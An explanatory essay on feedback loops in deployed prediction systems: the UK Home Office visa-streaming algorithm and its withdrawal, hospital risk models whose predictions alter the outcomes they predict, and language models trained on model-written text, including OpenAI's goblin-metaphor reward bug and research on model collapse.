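According to the Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for the case, the charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) and Foxglove, which brings legal cases about technology, spent a long time obtaining information about the tool. In June 2020, the two organisations asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful and suspend it until a "substantive review" was complete (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*).

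In their discrimination claim, the claimants argued that the Home Office was using nationality in a way that the minister's authorisation did not cover. The authorisation allowed officials to examine applicants of some nationalities more closely, but the claimants said that a red rating also influenced the decision itself, by making officials give more weight to unfavourable evidence. This argument did not depend on there being a feedback loop, because a single biased decision would be enough to support it.

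The second claim was irrationality. English courts can overturn a public body's decision on this ground if its reasoning makes no sense. The feedback loop was central to this claim, as the claimants argued that the tool could rate applicants as high-risk merely because it had done so with earlier applicants of the same nationality. They also said that the Home Office had failed to carry out a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to people whose data a system uses.

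The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory. On 3 August 2020, its lawyers wrote that it would stop using the tool from 7 August while it redesigned the process. The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. According to Personnel Today's *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm*, the lawyers said the redesign did not mean the department accepted the allegations. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The claimants got the tool withdrawn, but the court never ruled on whether it was unlawful or whether the feedback loop existed.

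### Withdrawal or redesign

The campaigners also questioned whether the government should use such tools at all. Foxglove argued that there had been too little debate about whether the public wanted "government by algorithm in the first place". A statement in IAS's *Home Office scraps algorithm* called on the government to ask experts and the public whether automation was appropriate before introducing more systems. On this view, a review that only measures how well a system works starts too late, because it assumes that the system should exist.

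The first argument for redesigning the tool is the number of applications, which reached 3.4 million in 2018. Bolt thought it sensible to sort them, despite his concerns about the ratings. The second is that human judgement can also carry old errors forward. A senior Home Office manager told Bolt that officials' local knowledge could "embed poor practice", and that a shared tool at least made the use of that knowledge consistent and open to audit. The members of Parliament concerned about African applicants had complained of prejudice among the officials themselves, and withdrawing a tool would not remove that prejudice.

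The argument for suspending the tool was strong. Years of updates and checks had not established whether the loop existed, and the Home Office would not let outsiders see the list. Suspension stopped new ratings from influencing decisions while someone investigated. These are weaker reasons to rule out sorting applications altogether, since a redesigned tool could leave refusals out of its risk data and the Home Office could test it without showing officials the ratings. Neither suspension nor redesign would correct the old refusals, which would stay on people's records unless officials reopened them.

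### The tools that followed

The first replacement did not use nationality. As Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, described it, staff checked each application for four attributes:

- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or recent residence in certain European countries
- a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- two years of employment, either the applicant's or a financial sponsor's
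- a planned stay of less than a month

An application with at least three of these attributes went to a junior official as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior one. Even this simple test could carry an earlier error forward, because someone the Home Office had wrongly refused could not have made that trip to the UK and so might lack the travel attribute when they next applied.

In October 2021, the Home Office reintroduced a list of countries whose applicants could face more rigorous checks. A month later, it introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), a database that partly automated the sorting of applications. David Neal, Bolt's successor, found that CARS appeared to comply with equality law and to identify complex applications accurately. But the Home Office was not routinely reviewing its assessments of the system's effects on equality, according to EIN's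 *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas*. Neal recommended regular reviews of these assessments and of the risk profiles, and the Home Office accepted all five of his recommendations. Such reviews would address the 2020 allegation only if they examined whether refusals still helped to keep a country on the list.

The Home Office has since extended automated sorting to other immigration work. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists tools that the department uses or is testing. One, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), helps to prioritise and assess cases. Another rates couples red or green to flag possible sham marriages. Chiusi writes that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information, and calls for a public register of government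 AI tools. A register would help outsiders check whether the results of earlier investigations affect who is flagged next.

Other tools write text for officials instead of sorting cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, examined one that summarises asylum cases and another that searches information about applicants' home countries. It found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Checking so few leaves the official deciding each case to catch almost every mistake, though even a small sample can give a good estimate of the error rate if it is random and contains enough cases.

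## Hospital risk models that change the outcomes they predict

An official who trusted a red rating could change the decision on a visa, but a doctor who trusts a risk score can change the outcome the score predicts. The hospital's record of that outcome may then be accurate and still mislead anyone who uses it to judge or retrain the model.

Hospitals use risk models to estimate the chance that a patient will die, return after discharge or develop a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who treat a patient early because of a warning can prevent the predicted outcome, which makes the prediction self-defeating. If they withhold treatment because a model predicts poor survival, the prediction can be self-fulfilling.

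### Warnings that prevent what they predict

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) gives the example of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care. Its use has reduced deaths and organ failure. But once staff act on a warning, nobody observes what would have happened to the patient under standard care.

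In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 80 would go into septic shock under standard care. A model flags 100 patients, including 60 of the 80. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 40 cases.

| | Standard care | Early treatment of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
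| Warnings that look correct | 60% | 20% |
| Shock cases that the model flagged | 75% | 50% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns. A reviewer who saw only the second column might withdraw the model for poor accuracy, because the 40 patients it helped to save count as false alarms. Retraining on these records would also make the next version underestimate how dangerous the flagged patients' symptoms are.

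### Predictions that make themselves true

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that rations ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and its model predicts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to help them, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receive it.

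The hospital also loses information when the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. Without ECMO, a patient it could have saved and a patient it could not have saved both die, and their deaths look the same in the record. As with selective labels, the hospital has no evidence about the option it didn't choose.

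### Retraining on affected outcomes

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-fulfilling effect with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. They assumed that a patient whom the model wrongly expected to die would receive only palliative care, which relieves symptoms, and would die as a result. They changed each such patient's label from "survived" to "died" and retrained the model on the altered data. They left the label unchanged when the model wrongly predicted survival, because they assumed those patients would die even with treatment.

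In the main tests, the models started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning they wrongly flagged a fifth of the survivors. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would have died anyway, a fully trusted model would therefore cause 180 of the 900 survivors to be recorded as deaths.

The false positive rate kept rising as the researchers updated the model, but the AUC (area under the curve), the most common measure of accuracy, barely changed. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The retrained model still ranked sicker patients above healthier ones, but it placed more of the healthier ones above the threshold for predicting death.

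A model retrained every year did better than one trained once on the first two years of data when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. Earlier research had recommended retraining on only the latest year to keep up with changes at the hospital. With the feedback loop, this was among the worst options because it discarded the older labels, which the loop had not affected.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time, and real doctors do not give up on every patient a model flags. The results are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The researchers also proposed testing for the loop by checking whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted rises after deployment. A routine review would probably treat such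 a rise as an improvement.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated mainly the self-defeating effect, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. When doctors in the simulation acted on a correct prediction of death and saved the patient, the label changed from "died" to "survived". The researchers set each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.

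An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after the first retraining, even when only 5% of the correct warnings saved someone. Results varied a lot between rounds, so this drop may exaggerate the lasting effect. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.48 instead of 0.60, and 0.41 when half of the correct warnings saved someone.

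Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model could make another less accurate. They simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent kidney injuries, which often precede death, and then trained a new model to predict deaths. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would have been without the kidney model. A reviewer who examined each model separately could easily miss the cause.

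When the hospital used both models at once, acting on one prediction could change the patient's condition and make the other out of date. This reduced the models' effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The 2022 version recommends issuing new predictions after every change in a patient's care, which means re-evaluating the individual prediction rather than the model.

The two teams got different results when they simulated removing affected patients before retraining. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, leaving out everyone the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, leaving out patients whose care had changed because of a prediction only partly restored performance. This second method also requires a record of which predictions staff acted on. Models that diagnose an existing condition are less affected by this problem,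 because later treatment cannot change whether the patient had the condition at the time.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A harmful model can pass an accuracy check even if it is never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. In the example, a hospital wants to spare patients the side effects if they are unlikely to live long. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

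With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

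Another standard check, calibration, compares predicted rates with actual ones. The model would fail this check, because it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But a useful model would fail too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A failed check can therefore show that outcomes have changed, but a reviewer needs other evidence to tell whether the model helped or harmed patients. Retraining would restore calibration without helping anyone, since the new model would correctly predict 20% survival and the hospital would continue to withhold treatment.

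Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
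| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row, and the sepsis warning in the last. The table holds only under simple conditions, including a model with one yes-or-no feature and an unchanged mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using it to judge past deployments, but not to approve new ones. For approval, they prefer a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

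The examples are theoretical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. In small cell lung cancer, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. Less treatment may well be right for many of these patients, but doctors cannot tell from the scores' accuracy alone, because it does not show how the patients would have done with more treatment.

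### Where repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence outcomes. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. Retraining then follows the rule

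θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The developers collect data while the current model is in use, then choose the model that best fits that data as the next one. If retraining returns the same model, that model is performatively stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which reflects how firmly the data determine the best parameters. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is one half, the distance at least halves each round.

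If the condition fails, repeated retraining may never produce a stable model. In a hypothetical hospital, every patient falls ill without preventive treatment and none do with it. If the model predicts low risk, doctors treat no one and everyone falls ill. The retrained model then predicts high risk, so doctors treat everyone and no one falls ill, which leads the next version to predict low risk again. Each version fits the latest data perfectly but is wrong about the next patients.

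Even when retraining settles, the result may not be good. Perdomo and colleagues explain why with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe two equally large groups of patients. Without a model, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group would have some outcome. The model predicts 50% plus θ for the high-risk group and 50% minus θ for the low-risk group. Its predictions are partly self-fulfilling and move the actual rates a further 0.2θ away from 50%.

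Retraining therefore sets the new θ to 20 percentage points plus a fifth of the old θ. Starting from zero, θ rises to 20, 24 and 24.8, and approaches 25. At 25, the model predicts 75% for the high-risk group, and 75% of the group have the outcome. A review would find the calibration perfect, although the model itself caused five of the 75 percentage points.

The model with the lowest possible error has θ at 33.3 points. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, even though it predicts 83% for the high-risk group when the actual rate is 77%. The exaggerated predictions push the rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal. They also proved that the stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence on the data.

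But "optimal" refers only to prediction error. If the outcome is death, the optimal model in this example causes more deaths in the high-risk group than the stable one. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain* (2024) points out that the theory also has no case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deployment. The retrained radiotherapy model would be stable and well calibrated, yet 20 more patients would die than if the hospital had never used it.

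### Evidence from models in use

There is less evidence from working health services than there is theory, and much of that evidence concerns drift with outside causes. However, a possible feedback loop arose when Scotland replaced the third version of its SPARRA score, which estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors could see the third version's scores while the data for the fourth were accumulating. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains the danger. If doctors had prevented admissions among people with a certain risk factor, the new version might treat the factor as harmless, which could divert care away from those people. The developers proposed giving doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which would make the predictions slightly less accurate. They identified the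 danger from the way the system worked and did not measure how much doctors' actions had changed the data.

The Scottish researchers also found that a fixed model showed no significant decline in accuracy when they tested it at later dates with patients' current information. But scores that they calculated once and never updated gradually became less accurate. In this case, regularly re-evaluating patients was more important than retraining the model.

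A national model that the US Department of Veterans Affairs used to predict hospital admission or death became less accurate between 2016 and 2021. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* links the decline to changes in patients and in how often the outcomes occurred, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, not to a feedback loop. The errors still shifted a measure of palliative care quality, because the department used the model to identify high-risk patients for that measure.

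There is also good evidence for frequent retraining. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared schedules for a model that predicts which children a hospital will admit. By 2024, a model retrained weekly had an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.799 for one that was never updated. The model that was never updated had also begun to underestimate the risk of the children most likely to be admitted. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly. But the researchers simulated the schedules on past records, where the predictions could not influence whom doctors admitted, so the results do not show how well retraining works once doctors act on the predictions.

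Accuracy figures for sepsis warnings are especially hard to interpret. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. The model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such a low AUC could partly reflect doctors preventing sepsis in patients the model had flagged. However, prevention is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. If the model had originally caught 90% of cases, doctors would have had to prevent about 94% of those for the missed cases to make up two-thirds of the cases that still occurred.

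A model's measured accuracy also depends on how reviewers count its predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as reviewers commonly do, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Counted that way, only 4% of alerts were correct. An annual report that gave only the 0.86 would not show how many false alerts staff receive.

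### The FDA's rules on changes and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its main tool for models that change is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits when it first applies for approval. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make, their risks and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again each time.

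This allows manufacturers to correct drift quickly, but how well it protects patients depends on what the plan measures. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring in the FDA's 2023 principles for these plans seems to focus mostly on predictive performance. A plan that permitted any update with a stable or rising AUC would allow the radiotherapy model. One that required withdrawal when accuracy fell could remove the sepsis warning that saved 40 people from shock. Plans could instead require manufacturers to track patients' outcomes and changes in treatment, although van Amsterdam and colleagues do not settle how to specify this safely in advance.

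In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including what should trigger a response. Okunola wrote in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (January 2026) that the FDA and European authorities stressed monitoring but did not specify how to detect drift.

*High Time for Pathology AI* (November 2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance for investigating or suspending a model, and retraining it only after someone has found the cause of a problem. This is better than retraining on a schedule, because a fall in accuracy caused by a new scanner and one caused by successful treatment call for opposite responses. However, reviewers need to check explicitly whether successful treatment is the cause. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI after deployment,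 sorts changes in performance into those linked to patients, to workflow and to the passage of time, with no separate category for a model's own effect on outcomes.

### Hospitals without the staff or data to monitor

Okunola reports that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine monitoring, and that the true outcomes may not be readily available. Measuring whether a model helps patients is harder still. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that hospitals often give extra help to every patient above a fixed score, so there are no comparable patients who went without it. Pausing the help would solve this problem, but the hospital might have to furlough or redeploy the team that provides it, and patients would go without help that may be working.

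One response is to use more of the data from each trial. Chen and colleagues point out that a randomised trial can keep the same team at work while providing a random comparison group. Analysts usually test a model's accuracy only on the patients who received no extra help. The researchers developed a way to include the patients who did receive it, by weighting them to resemble patients who would or would not have had the outcome without help. This made it easier to pick the better of two models from a small trial.

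Hospitals may not need a new trial for every update. *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes using the original trial to estimate a range for the effect of a later version. If both versions would alert doctors about a patient, or neither would, the trial already contains evidence about similar patients. The main uncertainty is about patients for whom only one version would send an alert. The method relies on an assumption about how outcomes depend on a model's performance, which hospitals would have to justify.

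Sharing the work would help smaller hospitals. Scotland's public health agency calculates SPARRA scores for the whole country, so one team can study a problem that no single practice could investigate. But local staff still have to record whether they acted on a prediction. Vaid and colleagues warn that without that record, developers may have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction from future training data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which requires the same information.

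These measures reduce the cost of monitoring but do not remove it. A hospital that cannot afford even a shared trial or a record of how staff use predictions could still use a model to prompt an extra check on a patient, since a mistake there usually wastes little more than staff time. It has much less justification for letting a prediction of poor survival decide who receives treatment. If the prediction is wrong, a patient who could have been saved may die untreated, and the death would make the prediction look correct in the record.

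## Language models trained on text written by models

A hospital's risk model affects its later training data through the care patients receive. Language models can affect later training data more directly, because developers often train one model on text another wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains a harmless case, in which the models behind ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

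### A reward that favoured goblins

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection, a stage called pre-training, and then shape its behaviour in further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to write answers similar to the examples they give it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

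OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach its models a "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that ChatGPT users could select. The reward for this style also unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI later compared answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the data sets it audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

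The reward applied only when the Nerdy setting was on, but the same model writes answers in every setting. As creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. Developers then used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the pattern. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5.

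A weak preference is enough to drive such a loop. Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention a creature, and a slightly biased reward leads the developers to keep 60% of these answers as training examples, compared with 50% of the others. If the next model reproduces the mix it learned from, about 2.4% of its answers will mention a creature, an increase that is easy to dismiss. After ten rounds of the same selection, the share would be 11%.

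OpenAI measured how the reward favored the habit and how the habit spread to other settings, so the evidence for those steps is good. It did not report training the same model with and without the reused outputs, so we don't know how much the reuse added to the habit.

### Two reviews and a model already in training

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

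A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that the Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other settings. This led the investigators to the reward.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy setting. OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may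 be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex but doesn't remove it from the model.

Both checks were triggered reviews. In the first, OpenAI measured how common the right words were but did not find out why. Repeating the same count every month would have tracked the problem better over time without revealing its cause. Looking for the cause in November might have led OpenAI to the faulty reward sooner, although OpenAI does not say whether the mentions were already concentrated in one setting.

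The overlap between models also limits what a review after launch can do. By the time users report a fault, the next model may already have learned from examples that contain it. Checking the training data before each run would avoid this delay, provided the reviewers know what to look for. Even a simple word filter took some judgement, because OpenAI's search also found suspicious uses of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

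The goblins did little harm, but the same loop could also spread harmful habits, such as confident mistakes that a reward slightly favoured. Users would probably find those mistakes harder to spot than goblins.

### Model collapse in a bell curve

The goblin loop made one feature of the text too common. In model collapse, features can instead become rarer until they disappear.

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Each round starts with n numbers drawn from a Gaussian, and their mean and variance define a new Gaussian. The next round uses only n numbers drawn from the new Gaussian.

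The calculated variance tends to be slightly too small. The true mean is unknown, so the calculation uses the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled numbers. If the variance is the plain average of the squared distances, each round multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/n. After t rounds, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance.

With n = 100, this leaves about 37% of the variance after 100 rounds. Suppose the numbers are people's heights, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 cm. At first, about one person in 740 is taller than two metres. After 100 rounds, only about one in three million is, assuming the mean is still 170 cm. The mean also shifts at random in every round, and nothing pulls it back towards the true value.

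Most runs lose more variance than average, because a few runs in which the variance stays high by luck pull the average up. The median run keeps only about 13% of its variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, keeps the expected variance constant, but the median run still loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

The variance shrinks more slowly when each round has more data. With 10,000 numbers in each round instead of 100, the expected variance would still be 99% of its starting value after 100 rounds.

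Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with a preprint in 2023 and a paper in *Nature* in 2024. They distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They also identified three sources of error. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises these as the limited sample (as in the Gaussian example), a model's limited ability to represent the data, and imperfections in the training process.

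They also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on real text, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' error in predicting real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Later generations also began to write text that the original model would never have produced, because they had learned from their predecessors' mistakes. These inherited errors did only limited damage to overall performance.

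### Keeping the old data

In the Gaussian example, each round discards all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with keeping the original data and adding each model's output to it. The paper analyses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from real data, and later models learn at least partly from their predecessors' predictions with random noise added.

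If T is the number of examples per round, d the number of features and σ² the variance of the noise, the first model's expected error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1).

When new data replace the old, this error is multiplied by the number of rounds, because every model adds its own error to the one it inherited. When the data accumulate, the examples added in round i make up only 1/i of the total. Their noise then contributes 1/i² to the squared error, so the multiplier is

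1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/i².

However many rounds there are, this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The researchers also considered a compromise in which the data set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. The multipliers are as follows:

| Round | Latest output only, fixed amount | Latest output only, growing amount | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
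| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The growing data set slows the damage, but only keeping the old data puts a limit on it. This doesn't require new real data, and the original examples still limit the damage even when they make up 1% of the total.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the error rose with every round, and by the eighth round one model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers instead added the stories to the previous data, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the experiment tested the value of keeping the original data, not the value of human writing.

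The results for images were less reassuring, because the error of models trained to generate faces kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Synthetic data can also do harm when the error is limited. In the regression example, the error can still end up 64% higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained purely on real data.

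### Whether collapse describes real training

Researchers largely agree that training a model on synthetic data alone leads to collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this inevitable, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training data as the standard remedy. Researchers disagree about how well the experiments reflect the way companies train their models.

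Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. Nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and leading AI companies already hold large collections of human writing. The researchers also found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the error had increased, while another considered it evidence against collapse because the error had levelled off. (Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, had also worked on the study of accumulating data.)

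Their other main argument is that total collapse would take a very long time. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the larger and more varied the data, the more rounds it takes before only one kind of example remains. With as much text as exists online, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

However, rare examples can vanish much sooner. Suppose one sentence in a million is in a certain dialect, and each model learns only from a million sentences written by its predecessor. Even if the model reproduces the dialect at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that the next sample will contain no examples of it. If that happens, the dialect cannot return unless someone adds it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare data, but consider it unclear how much and how fast.

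*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, a 2025 essay, argues that old model outputs can be valuable training data. An output may draw on a private document that no developer could otherwise obtain. It may also record the result of a long computation, which a later model can learn to reach more quickly. If a person picks the best of 1,024 outputs, the choice adds information. Much of this value depends on someone selecting or correcting the outputs, so it does not extend to all model-written text online.

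The strongest claims on the other side concern small amounts of synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that in the Gaussian case, keeping just 1% real data changes the outcome. Both findings can be correct. A little real data may stop a model's errors from growing without limit, but even a little synthetic data may still prevent the model from becoming as good as it could be.

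In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about small amounts on a larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on various mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rephrased, and the rest was new, textbook-style material that a model wrote from short prompts.

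Models trained on rephrased text showed no sign of collapse. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually outperformed web pages alone, but one with two-thirds did not.

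These results suggest that synthetic data does not always harm a model, and that basing it on human writing matters, since each rephrased page started from a real one. However, the web pages were unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning them up. Kang and colleagues also studied only one round of training, so they could not have detected errors that build up over several generations.

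### Rare cases behind a good average

Model collapse is therefore unlikely to make future models useless, despite what some early coverage suggested. A gradual loss of rare knowledge is more plausible, and reviewers could easily miss it. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern a minority language. The old model correctly answers 882 of the other questions and 15 of the minority-language ones, while the new model correctly answers 902 and 5. The overall score rises from 89.7% to 90.7%, even though the number of correct minority-language answers falls by two-thirds.

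*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its individual skills on school mathematics problems. Their results suggest that this training can strengthen skills the model already had and weaken those it had barely learned.

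A later paper, also called *Position* (2026), argues that model collapse particularly threatens communities whose languages have little text online, because synthetic text can more easily outnumber a small collection of real writing. Automatic filters meant to protect a model might make this worse by mistaking unusual but authentic language for machine output and removing the examples that most need protection.

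Regular re-evaluation can detect such losses if developers test on a fixed set of human-written examples that they never train on. The set would need enough rare cases to score separately. Developers would also need to compare each model with the first one as well as with its immediate predecessor, because small losses can add up. A test that samples recent web text would gradually include more model-written text and become easier for models with the same gaps.

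### Checking synthetic data before training

Before training on synthetic text, developers usually have a person, a program or another model check it, and they discard poor examples. This re-evaluation of the data can catch errors before they reach the next model.

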